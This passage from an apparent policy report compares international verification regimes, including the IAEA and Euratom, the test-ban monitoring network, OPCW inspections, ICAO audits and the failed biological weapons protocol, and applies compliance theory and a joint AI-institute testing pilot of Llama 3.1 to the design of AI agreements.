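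#### The 1992 revision

By 1990 the arrangement had produced much of the double inspection that the Europeans had tried to avoid. Thorstensen and Chitumbo, in *Safeguards in the European Union*, write that the IAEA took more than 300 samples in Euratom countries that year. They assume that Euratom took at least as many, although about half the combined number would have been enough. The two organisations were also developing separate video surveillance systems. Observing inspections instead of conducting them had saved little labour, because the observers still had to spend the day at the plant. At one uranium fuel plant, the IAEA needed 450 person-days of inspection a year.

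In April 1992 the heads of the IAEA and Euratom inspectorates agreed on a New Partnership Approach, which abandoned the observation system. Under the principle of "one job, one person", an inspector from either organisation could do a task for both, with quality controls that let the other rely on the result. The organisations would also share instruments and laboratories. At ordinary reactors, for example, Euratom staff could install and remove sealed cameras fitted with devices that recorded their location, and the two organisations would review the recordings together. The IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, told its board that the agency could accept a partnership but could not delegate its tasks to Euratom, because it had to be able to reach its own conclusions.

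The IAEA's inspection effort in the Euratom states then fell from about 3,000 person-days a year to about 1,200. Thorstensen and Chitumbo, who both worked for the IAEA, acknowledge that the closure of two large plants contributed to the fall. Fischer reports that the number of inspections fell by nearly 25 per cent, so inspections seem to have become much smaller as well as somewhat less frequent. The change was gradual. In November 1993, a British minister told Parliament that negotiations on the new approach were still going on (Hansard, 1993).

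The partnership worked better than the rules about where inspectors could go. To win over West Germany and Japan, governments agreed that IAEA inspectors would normally visit only certain points in plants the host country had declared. In 1991 the world learned that Iraq, a party to the NPT, had been running a large weapons programme that the IAEA had not detected. Fischer calls the limits on access crucial. They helped bring the industrial countries into the system, but they also allowed a determined violator to conceal its activities.

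### Nuclear tests: a monitoring system older than its treaty

The diplomats who negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans nuclear explosions of any size, started with a prototype of its monitoring system. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts, most of them seismologists, to work out how countries could share earthquake recordings to detect secret tests. Talks on the treaty began only in 1994.

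The Group tested its ideas in three international trials. According to Console's *The GSE Story*, stations in the first trial, in 1984, mainly exchanged short numerical summaries, such as the arrival time and strength of a wave. These were easy to send but left other countries dependent on the sender's reading of the signal. The Group agreed on a second trial in 1987 and ran it in 1991, with participants also exchanging the recorded waveforms. A report to the Conference on Disarmament lists 32 countries whose experts had contributed national research by then, including the United States, the Soviet Union, China, India, Pakistan and Iran.

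The third trial was close to a working global network. It began full operation on 1 January 1995, while diplomats were still negotiating. Ringdal (1996) gives the Group much of the credit for making seismology the most developed of the treaty's four monitoring techniques. The others detect radioactive particles and gases, underwater sound, and very low-pitched sound in the air. Ringdal was the Group's scientific secretary, but the sequence of trials supports the claim, because by 1995 operators had already found out which data formats and communication links worked.

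The trials could not settle who should run the test ban treaty's system. Sweden, Egypt and Brazil wanted the IAEA to run it, the United States and China were strongly opposed, and most countries were undecided, according to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997). After inviting the IAEA four times to make its case, the negotiators chose to create a new organisation in Vienna. It would be near the IAEA and share some of its facilities, but have its own budget and legal status.

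The nuclear test-ban treaty's negotiators argued longer over seats on its executive council. Countries with nuclear weapons wanted guaranteed seats, while Japan and the non-aligned countries rejected permanent ones. Iran proposed 65 members and Australia 41. A Moroccan mediator arrived at 45, divided among six regions, and the chairman raised this to 51 by adding one seat per region after pressure from African and European countries. At least a third of each region's seats go to countries that rank high on measures such as monitoring stations, expertise and budget contributions. The nuclear powers could therefore expect to be elected even though the treaty didn't guarantee them seats. Another seat in each region rotates alphabetically, so that neighbours can't permanently exclude a country.

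#### From a signal to an inspection

The *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1996) puts monitoring stations under the authority of the treaty organisation's secretariat, but countries own and operate the stations on their territory. The organisation pays for the main stations and for transmitting their data. Members share its costs according to the United Nations scale, which charges richer countries more, and a country two years behind on its contributions loses its vote. Every member receives all the raw and processed data. The secretariat analyses the signals, but member states decide for themselves whether an event was a nuclear explosion.

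A country that suspects another of testing can ask for an explanation, which is due within 48 hours. It can also request an on-site inspection straight away, based on data from the monitoring system, its own technical intelligence or both. The director-general forwards the request within six hours to the accused country, which has 72 hours to explain itself. The council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request, and an inspection needs at least 30 votes in favour.

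The 30-vote threshold was a late compromise between the United States, which wanted inspections to be easy to approve, and China, which wanted a two-thirds majority. In the 51-member council, a simple majority is 26 votes and two-thirds, the normal requirement for matters of substance, is 34. The treaty counts only votes in favour, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against, and any 22 members can block an inspection by staying away.

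#### Operating without a treaty in force

India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in Geneva, where decisions required consensus. Australia then took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. This got around India's objection, but the treaty enters into force only when 44 named countries with nuclear reactors, including India, have ratified it. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation (2025) reported that the treaty had 187 signatures and 178 ratifications in September 2025, but nine of the 44 had still not ratified. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999 despite years of successful trials.

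The signatories had prepared for a delay before the treaty took effect, though probably not for one of thirty years. On 19 November 1996 they created a Preparatory Commission to have the verification system ready on the day the treaty takes effect. Its work includes running the monitoring network and data centre provisionally, according to the organisation itself (CTBTO, 2025). The network now has about 300 stations, according to NORSAR (2025), the institute that runs six of them in Norway. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. The CTBTO Youth Group (2026) still described the Commission as preparing for the treaty to take effect.

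Without a treaty in force, there is no executive council and nobody can demand an inspection. The Commission has practised inspections, including large field exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014, but only in countries that invited it. When American officials said in 2019 that Russia was probably conducting very small tests, Russia denied it and no international team could inspect.

### Chemical weapons: who may name the culprit

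Chemical companies feared that OPCW inspectors would learn their trade secrets, so the Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex on confidentiality. Under the annex, OPCW staff see sensitive information only if their work requires it, and the director-general is responsible for protecting it. A special commission can hear complaints about breaches that involve both a member state and the OPCW. Other member states receive declarations and general reports on inspections, but not everything an inspector saw.

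The convention's strongest power is the challenge inspection. Any member can demand that inspectors visit any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The council has 41 members, so blocking an inspection takes 31 votes. The test-ban treaty instead requires the member requesting an inspection to win 30 votes before it can go ahead.

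The host can still negotiate access after the inspectors arrive, under an arrangement negotiators call managed access. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit the inspectors to rooms they choose at random. It must then make every reasonable effort to satisfy their concerns in other ways.

No country requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Members may have avoided them because a search that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser and may help clear a guilty country. The threat of inspection may also have deterred cheating, but the lack of requests is not enough to tell which explanation is right. The OPCW has, however, carried out thousands of routine inspections of declared sites. Members fund the organisation mostly according to the United Nations scale of assessments, but countries that possessed chemical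 weapons had to pay for inspections of the weapons' storage and destruction.

The convention did not clearly say whether the OPCW could name the users of chemical weapons. From 2015 a joint body with the United Nations did so in Syria, under a mandate from the Security Council, and it blamed both the Syrian government and Islamic State. Russia vetoed its renewal in late 2017. Britain and its allies then turned to the OPCW's full membership, where no member has a veto. At a special session on 27 June 2018, the members voted 82 to 24 to have the secretariat identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, exceeding the required two-thirds of members voting.

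Russia argued that the decision created a power the convention didn't contain, and that only an amendment could add it. The choice of procedure determined the outcome, because a single negative vote can defeat an amendment. Supporters replied that the convention already makes the organisation responsible for ensuring that the convention is implemented, and lets the conference of members act on any matter within its scope. Both arguments have some basis in the text, and the OPCW has no court that automatically decides between them.

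Opponents next contested the budget for the new work, which passed by 99 votes to 27 in November 2018. The team issued its first report in April 2020 and found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in March 2017. A year later the members suspended Syria's voting rights, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions. The new power therefore had consequences, but the OPCW now decided much less often by consensus. The dispute also extended to the confidentiality rules. After internal documents about an attack in Douma leaked, an inquiry concluded in 2020 that two former inspectors had breached their obligations, while critics presented the men as whistleblowers.

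### Civil aviation: comply or file a difference

An airliner may cross a dozen countries in a day, and its crew needs to know each country's rules. The 1944 Chicago Convention made the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) responsible for setting common standards. But governments were unwilling to let an international body legislate for their airlines, and some could not have met strict standards.

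The convention lets ICAO's council adopt a standard by a two-thirds vote, and the standard takes effect unless a majority of all members object. A country that finds it impracticable to comply doesn't need permission to deviate, but it must notify ICAO of the difference between its practice and the standard. ICAO then informs the other members. Countries can't deviate from ICAO's rules of the air over the high seas, which no country governs, because two aircraft on a collision course can't follow separate national rules.

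ICAO's system was weak because it relied on countries to report on themselves. A government might fail to report that its rules differed from an ICAO standard because it had never compared the two. In 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York, and two years later the United States began publicly assessing whether foreign aviation authorities met ICAO standards. It could restrict the flights of airlines from countries that failed. Many countries failed, and their governments disliked being judged by the United States.

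The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) began voluntary, confidential safety audits in the mid-1990s. Its members made them compulsory from 1999, more than half a century after signing the Chicago Convention. They later widened the audits to nearly all safety standards and published more of the results, although reports on airport security remain restricted. ICAO pays for the audits out of its general budget.

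ICAO's auditors give the government a list of findings, and the government writes a plan to address them. If the government doesn't fix an immediate danger, ICAO announces a "significant safety concern". ICAO can't ground an airline, but other countries can act on the announcement. It did this to Thailand in June 2015 after an audit found faults in how the government licensed airlines. Japan and South Korea had already stopped Thai carriers from adding flights. Thailand rewrote its procedures and rechecked its airlines, and ICAO lifted the warning in October 2017. Thailand had a strong incentive to comply because it depends on tourism, but a country with little air traffic has less to lose.

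ICAO is also an earlier example of work starting before a treaty was in force. A provisional organisation opened in Montreal in 1945 under a separate interim agreement and worked on standards until the convention took effect in April 1947.

### Biological weapons: the protocol that failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but created no inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history. In 1992 and 1993 government experts reviewed 21 possible ways to check compliance and concluded that a combination could be useful. Negotiations on a binding protocol began in January 1995.

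By March 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a complete draft of about 200 pages. Under it, countries would declare their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and some other facilities. A new organisation would visit a limited number of declared sites chosen at random, seek clarification of doubtful declarations, and investigate suspected violations if its council allowed it. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said that further changes would not make it acceptable. The group worked by consensus, so the negotiations stopped.

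The Bush administration mainly argued that the protocol would not catch cheats. The equipment that makes a vaccine can also grow a weapon, a small undeclared laboratory can hold a dangerous programme, and its staff can clean it before inspectors arrive. Supporters replied that the protocol did not need to prove a country's innocence, because declarations would give intelligence agencies something to compare with what they knew, and visits would force a cheating government to keep up a more elaborate cover story. They could point to Iraq, where United Nations inspectors traced unexplained imports of growth media (nutrients used to cultivate bacteria) and extracted an admission in 1995. But those inspectors had Security Council backing after a war and far greater powers than the protocol offered.

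The administration also feared that visitors would learn the weak points of the country's biodefence and the secrets of American drug companies. The draft addressed this through managed access, which let the host decide how much visitors saw. Supporters said that American firms already admitted OPCW inspectors, and several governments reported from practice visits that companies could protect their secrets. The pharmaceutical industry still worried that a skilled biologist might learn a lot from the layout of a production line. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built a model germ factory and planned to engineer a more potent strain of anthrax for defensive research. Critics of the decision saw this as evidence that the government was protecting activities that other countries might have questioned.

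Western countries coordinate controls on exports that could help a weapons programme, and the administration also objected that other states would use the protocol to attack these controls. Iran and several other countries did want them loosened. Supporters of the draft answered that each government would still be free to refuse an export.

Washington's objections conflicted, because stronger inspections would have been better at catching cheats but more dangerous to secrets. Negotiators had already weakened the draft, partly to satisfy the United States. The main question was whether modest transparency was worth a modest risk of exposure. Experience could have helped to answer it, but most practice visits involved only one country, and the negotiators never ran a shared trial as the seismologists had. A trial might not have changed the result, because an administration sceptical of arms-control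 treaties had just taken office. The convention's members created a support office with three staff in 2006, but did not set up a working group with a mandate to discuss verification again until 2022.

### The five cases compared

| Case | Who decides | Who pays | Who sees the data | How a doubtful finding is handled | Work before entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA and Euratom | They plan together; the IAEA reaches its own conclusion | Each pays its own costs | The two inspectorates; the IAEA board where necessary | Liaison Committee, then the IAEA board | Euratom already had its own inspections |
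| Test-ban treaty | Council of 51; states judge events themselves | Members, on the UN scale | All members | Explanation, then inspection if 30 vote for it | Monitoring runs; inspections cannot |
| OPCW | Council of 41 and the full membership | Members; weapons possessors paid for checks on their weapons | Staff who need it; members get reports | Challenge inspection unless 31 vote against it | Rules and training, 1993 to 1997 |
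| ICAO | Council sets standards; each state may file differences | Members | Members; safety results partly public | The state's correction plan, then a public warning | Provisional body, 1945 to 1947 |
| Biological protocol (draft) | New organisation with a council | Members, on the UN scale | The organisation, within limits set by the host | Clarification, then an investigation if the council allows it | None; talks collapsed |

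Governments mostly agreed to let an international staff collect facts but resisted letting it conclude that a state had cheated. The test-ban treaty leaves that judgment to member states, and the OPCW's members divided bitterly when they gave it to the secretariat. An AI testing body would meet less resistance if it reported what a model can do and, like the OECD's system for chemicals, let each government decide what to restrict.

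Funding caused fewer disputes than membership or access. Negotiators usually adopted the United Nations scale of assessments, and the OPCW's budget became contentious only because some members opposed the work it funded. But few countries host advanced AI developers, and the others may object to paying for inspections of a handful of rich companies. The rule that possessors of chemical weapons pay for verification is a precedent for charging those whose activities require the checks.

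The parties shared data most freely when it revealed little beyond what they needed to verify. A seismic recording can show that something exploded but reveals almost nothing about the bomb's design, so every member of the test-ban system can have it. An inspector in a fuel plant or a drug factory may learn commercial secrets, so the rules for sharing inspection data are much tighter. A training compute total is more like the seismic recording, although a government may still consider it sensitive, while direct access to an unreleased model is more like the factory inspection. An AI agreement may therefore need separate rules for compute reports and test results, even if one body receives both.

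When a case is doubtful, who has to assemble a majority matters as much as how large it must be. Undecided governments in effect block an inspection that needs positive votes, as under the test-ban treaty, but allow one that goes ahead unless members vote to stop it, as under the OPCW's rule. Yet that rule has never been used in a real accusation, which suggests that a formally strong right may be too politically damaging to exercise. ICAO's milder system of correction plans is used regularly, partly because an unsafe airline is more often a sign of weak administration than of bad faith. Errors in compute reports would often come from weak administration too.

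Countries can most easily start work before a treaty enters into force when the work needs only willing participants. The seismologists could exchange recordings without a treaty because each country operated its own stations and could withdraw. Government institutes that test AI models can practise together in the same way, without waiting for an international AI agency to be created. But joint practice doesn't give them the right to enter a site against its owner's wishes. The test-ban organisation still lacks that right after three decades, although its monitoring network works.

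## Theory and statistics: when treaties are carried out

The regimes in the case studies differ in too many ways for a comparison to show what made governments carry out their promises. Lawyers and political scientists have looked for more general answers, first through theory and later through statistics on many treaties. They disagree mainly about how often governments break their promises deliberately, and therefore about whether an agreement needs penalties, or better drafting and more staff instead.

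### Vague terms and weak administrations

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states tend to keep the treaties they sign, though they doubt that anyone could prove it. For example, Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to weigh the obligations it kept against those it broke. They consider the opposite claim, that states break treaties whenever it suits them, just as unprovable. They prefer their assumption because it draws attention to problems that officials can fix.

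It is also plausible that states usually carry out the treaties they sign. Governments have too few staff to keep reassessing whether each rule benefits them, so ministries normally follow a rule once it exists. No state has to sign a treaty that goes against its interests, and long negotiations change both the text and what officials believe their interests to be. Officials also feel bound by law; otherwise they would be unlikely to spend years arguing over wording.

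If states usually mean to comply, most breaches must have another explanation, such as vague treaty language. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to test parts of a space-based missile defence, but a treaty with the Soviet Union restricted such tests. A legal unit in the Defense Department checked every planned test against its own detailed rules and approved those whose design limits kept them within the treaty. But the rules were classified, and outsiders could not always observe the limits. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests cleared in the same way. Foreign governments would face a similar problem if an AI developer applied an unpublished rule for what counts as training compute. More detailed drafting helps only up to a point, because precise texts create loopholes and may become so complicated that only a few experts understand them.

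Weak administration can also keep governments from carrying out a treaty. A government can comply with a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests simply by not testing, but it needs laws, inspectors and technical knowledge to control what companies do. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, required members to report their consumption every year. Four years later, only about half had fully done so. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries that couldn't produce the figures without technical help. This may be less of a problem for compute reporting, since the countries with the largest AI developers have capable administrations, but a small country that hosts rented data centres could struggle.

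Chayes and Chayes add that large economic changes take time, so a treaty may look widely disregarded in its early years. They also think a regime can survive a good deal of non-compliance, much as the police tolerate drivers slightly above the speed limit. The missile-defence treaty remained in force for years while the Soviet Union had a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, although the treaty allowed such radars only on the edge of the country. The Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. Chayes and Chayes credit this to persistent diplomatic pressure, which they consider cheaper and more realistic than sanctions. They also recommend better procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and openness about what each party is doing.

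### Easy promises

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally good but reject the conclusion that enforcement matters little. They compare treaties to school orchestras. Suppose one school district cuts rehearsals and a rival district doesn't. A board member from the first district counts about the same number of mistakes at concerts in both and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her district's orchestras may have switched from Mahler to easier pieces. Governments likewise choose what to promise, and they seldom spend years negotiating an agreement that they expect members to break.

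Downs and colleagues measure how demanding a treaty is by its "depth", or how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They argue that as depth increases, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits. In their numerical example, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without a treaty. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent will hold if each country would respond to a violation by suspending the treaty for two periods. Even the threat of permanent suspension can't sustain a cut of more than 37.19 per cent. The figures depend on assumed pay-offs, but the pattern is that deeper agreements need heavier penalties.

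Many well-kept treaties are shallow on this measure. The first American-Soviet agreement on strategic arms, in 1972, froze the number of land-based missile launchers at roughly the level the two countries already had or were building. The second, in 1979, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent. Most of the reduction in ozone-damaging emissions came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol. Trade obligations, by contrast, did become steadily more demanding, but governments strengthened enforcement at the same time. They had authorised sanctions only once under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. Under the World Trade Organization, if a country neither stops a violation nor pays compensation, retaliation goes ahead unless the members unanimously reject it.

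### What would separate the two views

Downs and colleagues propose two tests. If enforcement is unimportant, many treaties should have changed states' behaviour dramatically without any threat of punishment. If breaches are mostly accidental, the known violations should result from unclear terms or from states lacking the means to comply.

Downs and colleagues have the stronger case on the evidence about violations. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s let the United States convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, and two of these ships weighed closer to 36,000 tons. A Japanese cruiser was 20 per cent heavier than announced. Both navies had the means to weigh their ships. European subsidies for wheat flour and pasta broke trade rules that everyone involved understood.

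The evidence on depth is less clear. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, Washington and Moscow agreed to large cuts in missiles, warheads and conventional forces with little provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was disappearing, so the cuts may have changed less than they seem to have. That is plausible, but a treaty's depth depends on what governments would have done without it, which nobody can observe. A defender of the theory can therefore always suggest that a deep, unenforced treaty was actually shallow.

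Both pairs of remedies appear in the history of oil tankers, which both works cite as support. From 1954 an international agreement limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and captains widely ignored it. In 1978 governments changed the rule to require new tankers to carry ballast water in separate tanks, which keeps oil out of it, and compliance was almost perfect. Chayes and Chayes emphasise that officials could easily check for the tanks. Downs and colleagues emphasise that ports could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, and that a day's detention cost its operator about 20,000 dollars. The reform made violations both easier to see and more expensive, so the result can't show which change mattered more. Comparing ports that inspected ships equally well but detained them at different rates would be more informative.

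The same caution applies to an AI agreement. If it calls only for a compute estimate developers already make for their own planning, nearly all of them may report. Their reports would show that the reporting procedure works, but not that they would respect a limit on training.

### How likely detection has to be

Under either view a party is more likely to comply if it expects others to notice a violation. A small calculation shows how likely detection must be. The figures are only an illustration. Count the pay-off from complying as zero. A party that cheats without being detected gains g, and one that is detected loses L, which includes penalties, damage to its reputation and the loss of other parties' cooperation. If p is the probability of detection, cheating is worth on average

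(1 − p)g − pL

The party complies when this is no more than zero, which means

p ≥ g/(g + L)

With g = 1 and L = 4, p must reach 0.2, so an inspector who catches one violation in five is good enough. If a cheat that is caught loses only as much as it hoped to gain (L = 1), the inspector has to catch half.

False alarms raise the probability of detection, p, needed to deter cheating. Suppose g = 1 and L = 4, and an honest party has a 10 per cent chance of being wrongly found in breach and losing 4. Complying then means losing 0.4 on average, and p has to reach 0.28 before cheating is no better than complying. Noisy measurements, such as the seismic estimates of Soviet test yields, therefore weaken the incentive to comply even if they catch cheats as often as precise ones would.

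The calculation also assumes that the other parties act on the violations they detect. National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington typically avoids confronting violations to protect the negotiating process. If the other parties respond to only half of the violations they detect, and the cheat otherwise keeps its gain, p must double to 0.4. If they respond to fewer than one in five, even perfect detection won't deter a cheat with these pay-offs. The Krasnoyarsk case suggests that a slow response can sometimes work, but the Soviet government also wanted further arms agreements, and the United States had tied progress on those to the radar.

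Inspections can also harm the inspected party by revealing its secrets. Suppose the agreement is worth 0.5 to that party, and inspections that detect cheating with probability p reveal secrets worth c × p. The party will accept inspections only if c × p is at most 0.5. If c = 1, it will accept any p up to 0.5, so the two sides can settle on a level between 0.2 and 0.5. If c = 4, it will accept at most 0.125, which is below the 0.2 the inspector needs. No level of inspection then satisfies both, even though both would gain from an agreement that each could trust. In practice the problem may be worse, because a party that inspections harm more also loses less when an agreement collapses.

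### When inspection is itself a threat

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) builds a fuller theory on this conflict between transparency and security. In its model, one state may try to acquire new weapons and a second state wants to prevent it. In each period, the second state either offers a settlement or takes a costly step, such as going to war or building up its own forces. The first state decides whether to admit monitors, whether to accept the offer and whether to arm in secret. Monitors make secret arming easier to detect, but they may also learn things that would help the second state in a war.

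For a deal without inspectors, the state that could arm must satisfy this condition:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is what the state can expect from cheating. It spends k on an attempt that succeeds with probability λ, and success would leave it better off by G than if the other side caught and punished it. On the left, S is the value that the deal saves the two states by avoiding arming and conflict. The state loses S if its attempt succeeds, because the new weapons then become obvious, or if the attempt fails but the other side detects it, which happens with probability τ. The factor δ is below one because these results come a period later. As in the simpler calculation, a greater temptation requires better detection.

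Satellites and spies may detect enough by themselves. If they don't, the first state can admit inspectors, which raises τ. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned nothing except whether the state was arming, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation. With good enough monitoring, the state would gain no more military advantage by cheating than it could have without a deal, and the deal would save both sides money.

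But inspectors usually learn more. Above some level of access, the second state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping its promise. The first state foresees this and refuses. A deal is possible only if some level of access is enough to deter cheating but still safe. Coe and Vaynman reach a similar result when both states can arm and inspect each other.

#### Iraq, battleships and missiles

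Iraq suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors until the 2003 war. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so to protect Saddam Hussein. Almost all the obstruction happened at places connected with his security, such as his palaces and the sites of the Special Security Office, which guarded him and was also responsible for concealing weapons programmes. The United States was helping his domestic opponents at the time, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to inspectors would endanger the regime.

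This case supports the theory's central claim but doesn't fit the model perfectly. In the model, both states know how dangerous inspections are to the inspected side, but senior American officials didn't understand Iraq's fears and took its refusals as a sign that it was hiding weapons. Misunderstanding may have contributed to the war alongside the conflict over access. Coe and Vaynman also report that Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, so a deal would have required permanent inspections.

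Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build and spies could easily see them, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Checking land and air forces would have required access to factories and stores. The British Admiralty resisted inspections partly because they would have shown its rivals that its stocks of some war materials had fallen dangerously low. Downs and colleagues, however, cite a historian who found that the United States missed most of Japan's naval violations. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that spies couldn't detect small excesses in tonnage, which the Admiralty considered unimportant. Monitoring without inspectors was adequate only because governments were willing to overlook some cheating.

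The 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because the same two countries negotiated about the same weapons twice. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, which the Soviet Union refused and which American officials later decided they couldn't accept either. In the second round, from 1985, the negotiators limited inspections of missile production to one plant and chose equipment that revealed little about permitted missiles. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals were mostly hiding inefficiency. The treaty followed, as the theory predicts. But the Soviet Union also had a new leader who wanted better relations, which may explain both the agreement and the more relaxed view of inspections.

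Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases were therefore important, but fear of inspections did not necessarily cause all of that spending. Their model leaves out the political disputes that can stop governments from seeking a deal at all. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, recognises the problem of proving compliance without helping spies, but starts with why adversaries negotiate.

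The theory indicates where AI agreements will be difficult. Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict to be mild when the thing to be limited is large, slow to build and easy to tell from civilian equipment, and when few other secrets are kept in the same place. A data centre is large, but the same chips can serve a shopping site or a military project, and the building may hold customers' data and unreleased models. A government can therefore report a compute total more easily than it can let foreigners verify it on site. Private ownership may help for now, because Coe and Vaynman consider civilian sites less sensitive than military ones, but it will help less if governments start to see advanced models as military assets. A trusted third party that reports only whether a country is complying could in principle remove the conflict, and engineers are working on devices intended to do the same.

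### Pooling the evaluations

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) uses a meta-analysis to pool estimates of treaties' effects from separate studies. Hoffman writes in an article for Democracy Without Borders that his team went through 24,096 records from 11 databases over ten years and found 224 quantitative evaluations. The meta-analysis used 82 higher-quality studies.

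Only treaties on trade and finance consistently produced their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security mostly did not, and some may have done harm. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* cites the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the analysis linked to a probable rise in child labour. But a rise in the figures after a country joins a treaty can also reflect better counting.

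Hoffman and colleagues found that enforcement mechanisms were the only feature negotiators can choose that had the potential to make treaties outside trade and finance more effective. In a short summary, they list treaties with enforcement among the exceptions to the general failure of treaties. Poirier and Hoffman are more tentative in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, where they write only that enforcement "could" lead to more effective treaties.

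The result on enforcement favours Downs and colleagues, as does the success of trade treaties, which have unusually strong penalties. But trade, unlike human rights, has exporters who benefit directly and press their governments to keep markets open. Hoffman and colleagues also found that effective treaties worked more through socialisation and shared norms than through slow legal change, which is closer to what Chayes and Chayes would expect.

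An average across such different treaties doesn't predict how any particular one will perform, even if statisticians convert the results to a common scale. A study of a trade agreement may measure export volumes, while a study of a human rights treaty may measure torture or child labour. Countries also choose which treaties to join, which can bias the results. If governments join mainly when they already intend to act, the treaty will seem more effective than it is, and if they join because a problem is getting worse, it will seem less effective. The evaluations also depend on good data, which are more plentiful for trade than for secret weapons programmes.

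A treaty may be implementable and still fail to produce its intended effect. Chayes and Chayes mention that members of the international whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the quotas were too high and the whale population crashed. Countries could likewise comply fully with an AI agreement that fails because its compute threshold is in the wrong place.

### What surviving regimes can't show

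Selection bias arises when the cases researchers can observe differ systematically from those they can't. It affects lessons from treaties at several stages. Governments negotiate on only some problems, accept only some obligations, and maintain only some of the resulting regimes. Scholars then write mostly about the regimes that last.

A feature common among surviving agreements may therefore have nothing to do with their survival. Suppose negotiators hold joint technical trials in eight out of ten attempts at an agreement, and the trials make no difference. Eight out of ten surviving agreements will also have had trials, and someone who studies only those agreements may conclude that trials helped them survive. To learn whether trials help, researchers also need to know how common they were among the failed attempts.

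If Coe and Vaynman are right, the surviving agreements are also a biased sample of inspection procedures, because agreements appear mainly where outside monitoring is sufficient or inspectors can be kept away from important secrets. Procedures that succeeded in these easier cases won't necessarily help where inspections would reveal much more. A working regime shows that a procedure is possible under particular conditions, but not how often it would succeed elsewhere.

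Failed agreements and changes within a single regime help explain when treaties are carried out. The nuclear test-ban treaty had three international trials and still hasn't entered into force, so good trials are not sufficient. The protocol on biological weapons collapsed without a shared trial, but a trial might not have saved it. Comparing tankers before and after 1978, or the two rounds of missile talks, keeps the subject and many of the parties the same. Even then, several things changed at once, so these comparisons narrow the possible explanations but don't identify a single one.

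## Experiments: government institutes testing the same AI model

Unlike a treaty negotiation, an AI test can be rerun with one setting changed. Between October 2024 and July 2025, members of the Network tested AI models together three times. They cared more about whether their methods agreed than about the scores.

### The pilot: three institutes, one model

The American, British and Singaporean institutes first tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model from Meta. Meta had published the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so the institutes could test it without asking for access. Their technical staff met every week and recorded their settings. They used two testing programs, Inspect from Britain and Moonshot from Singapore.

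The Singapore AI Safety Institute lists three public benchmarks. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. SQuAD2.0 is a set of questions about given passages, including some the passages can't answer, which test whether the model invents answers. MMMLU tests knowledge in fourteen languages, but only the American institute ran it, so its results couldn't be compared between testers. Llama did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The American institute had written all its worked examples in English, which may have widened the gap.

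On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight, but Singapore at first got 89.9 per cent, well below the others. After the teams debugged the code together, its score rose to 96.2 per cent. On SQuAD2.0, the institutes' scores stayed far apart.

| Institute | GSM8K (% correct) | SQuAD2.0 (F1 score) | Method on SQuAD2.0 |
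|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (at first 89.9) | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| Britain | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

#### Is the remaining gap real?

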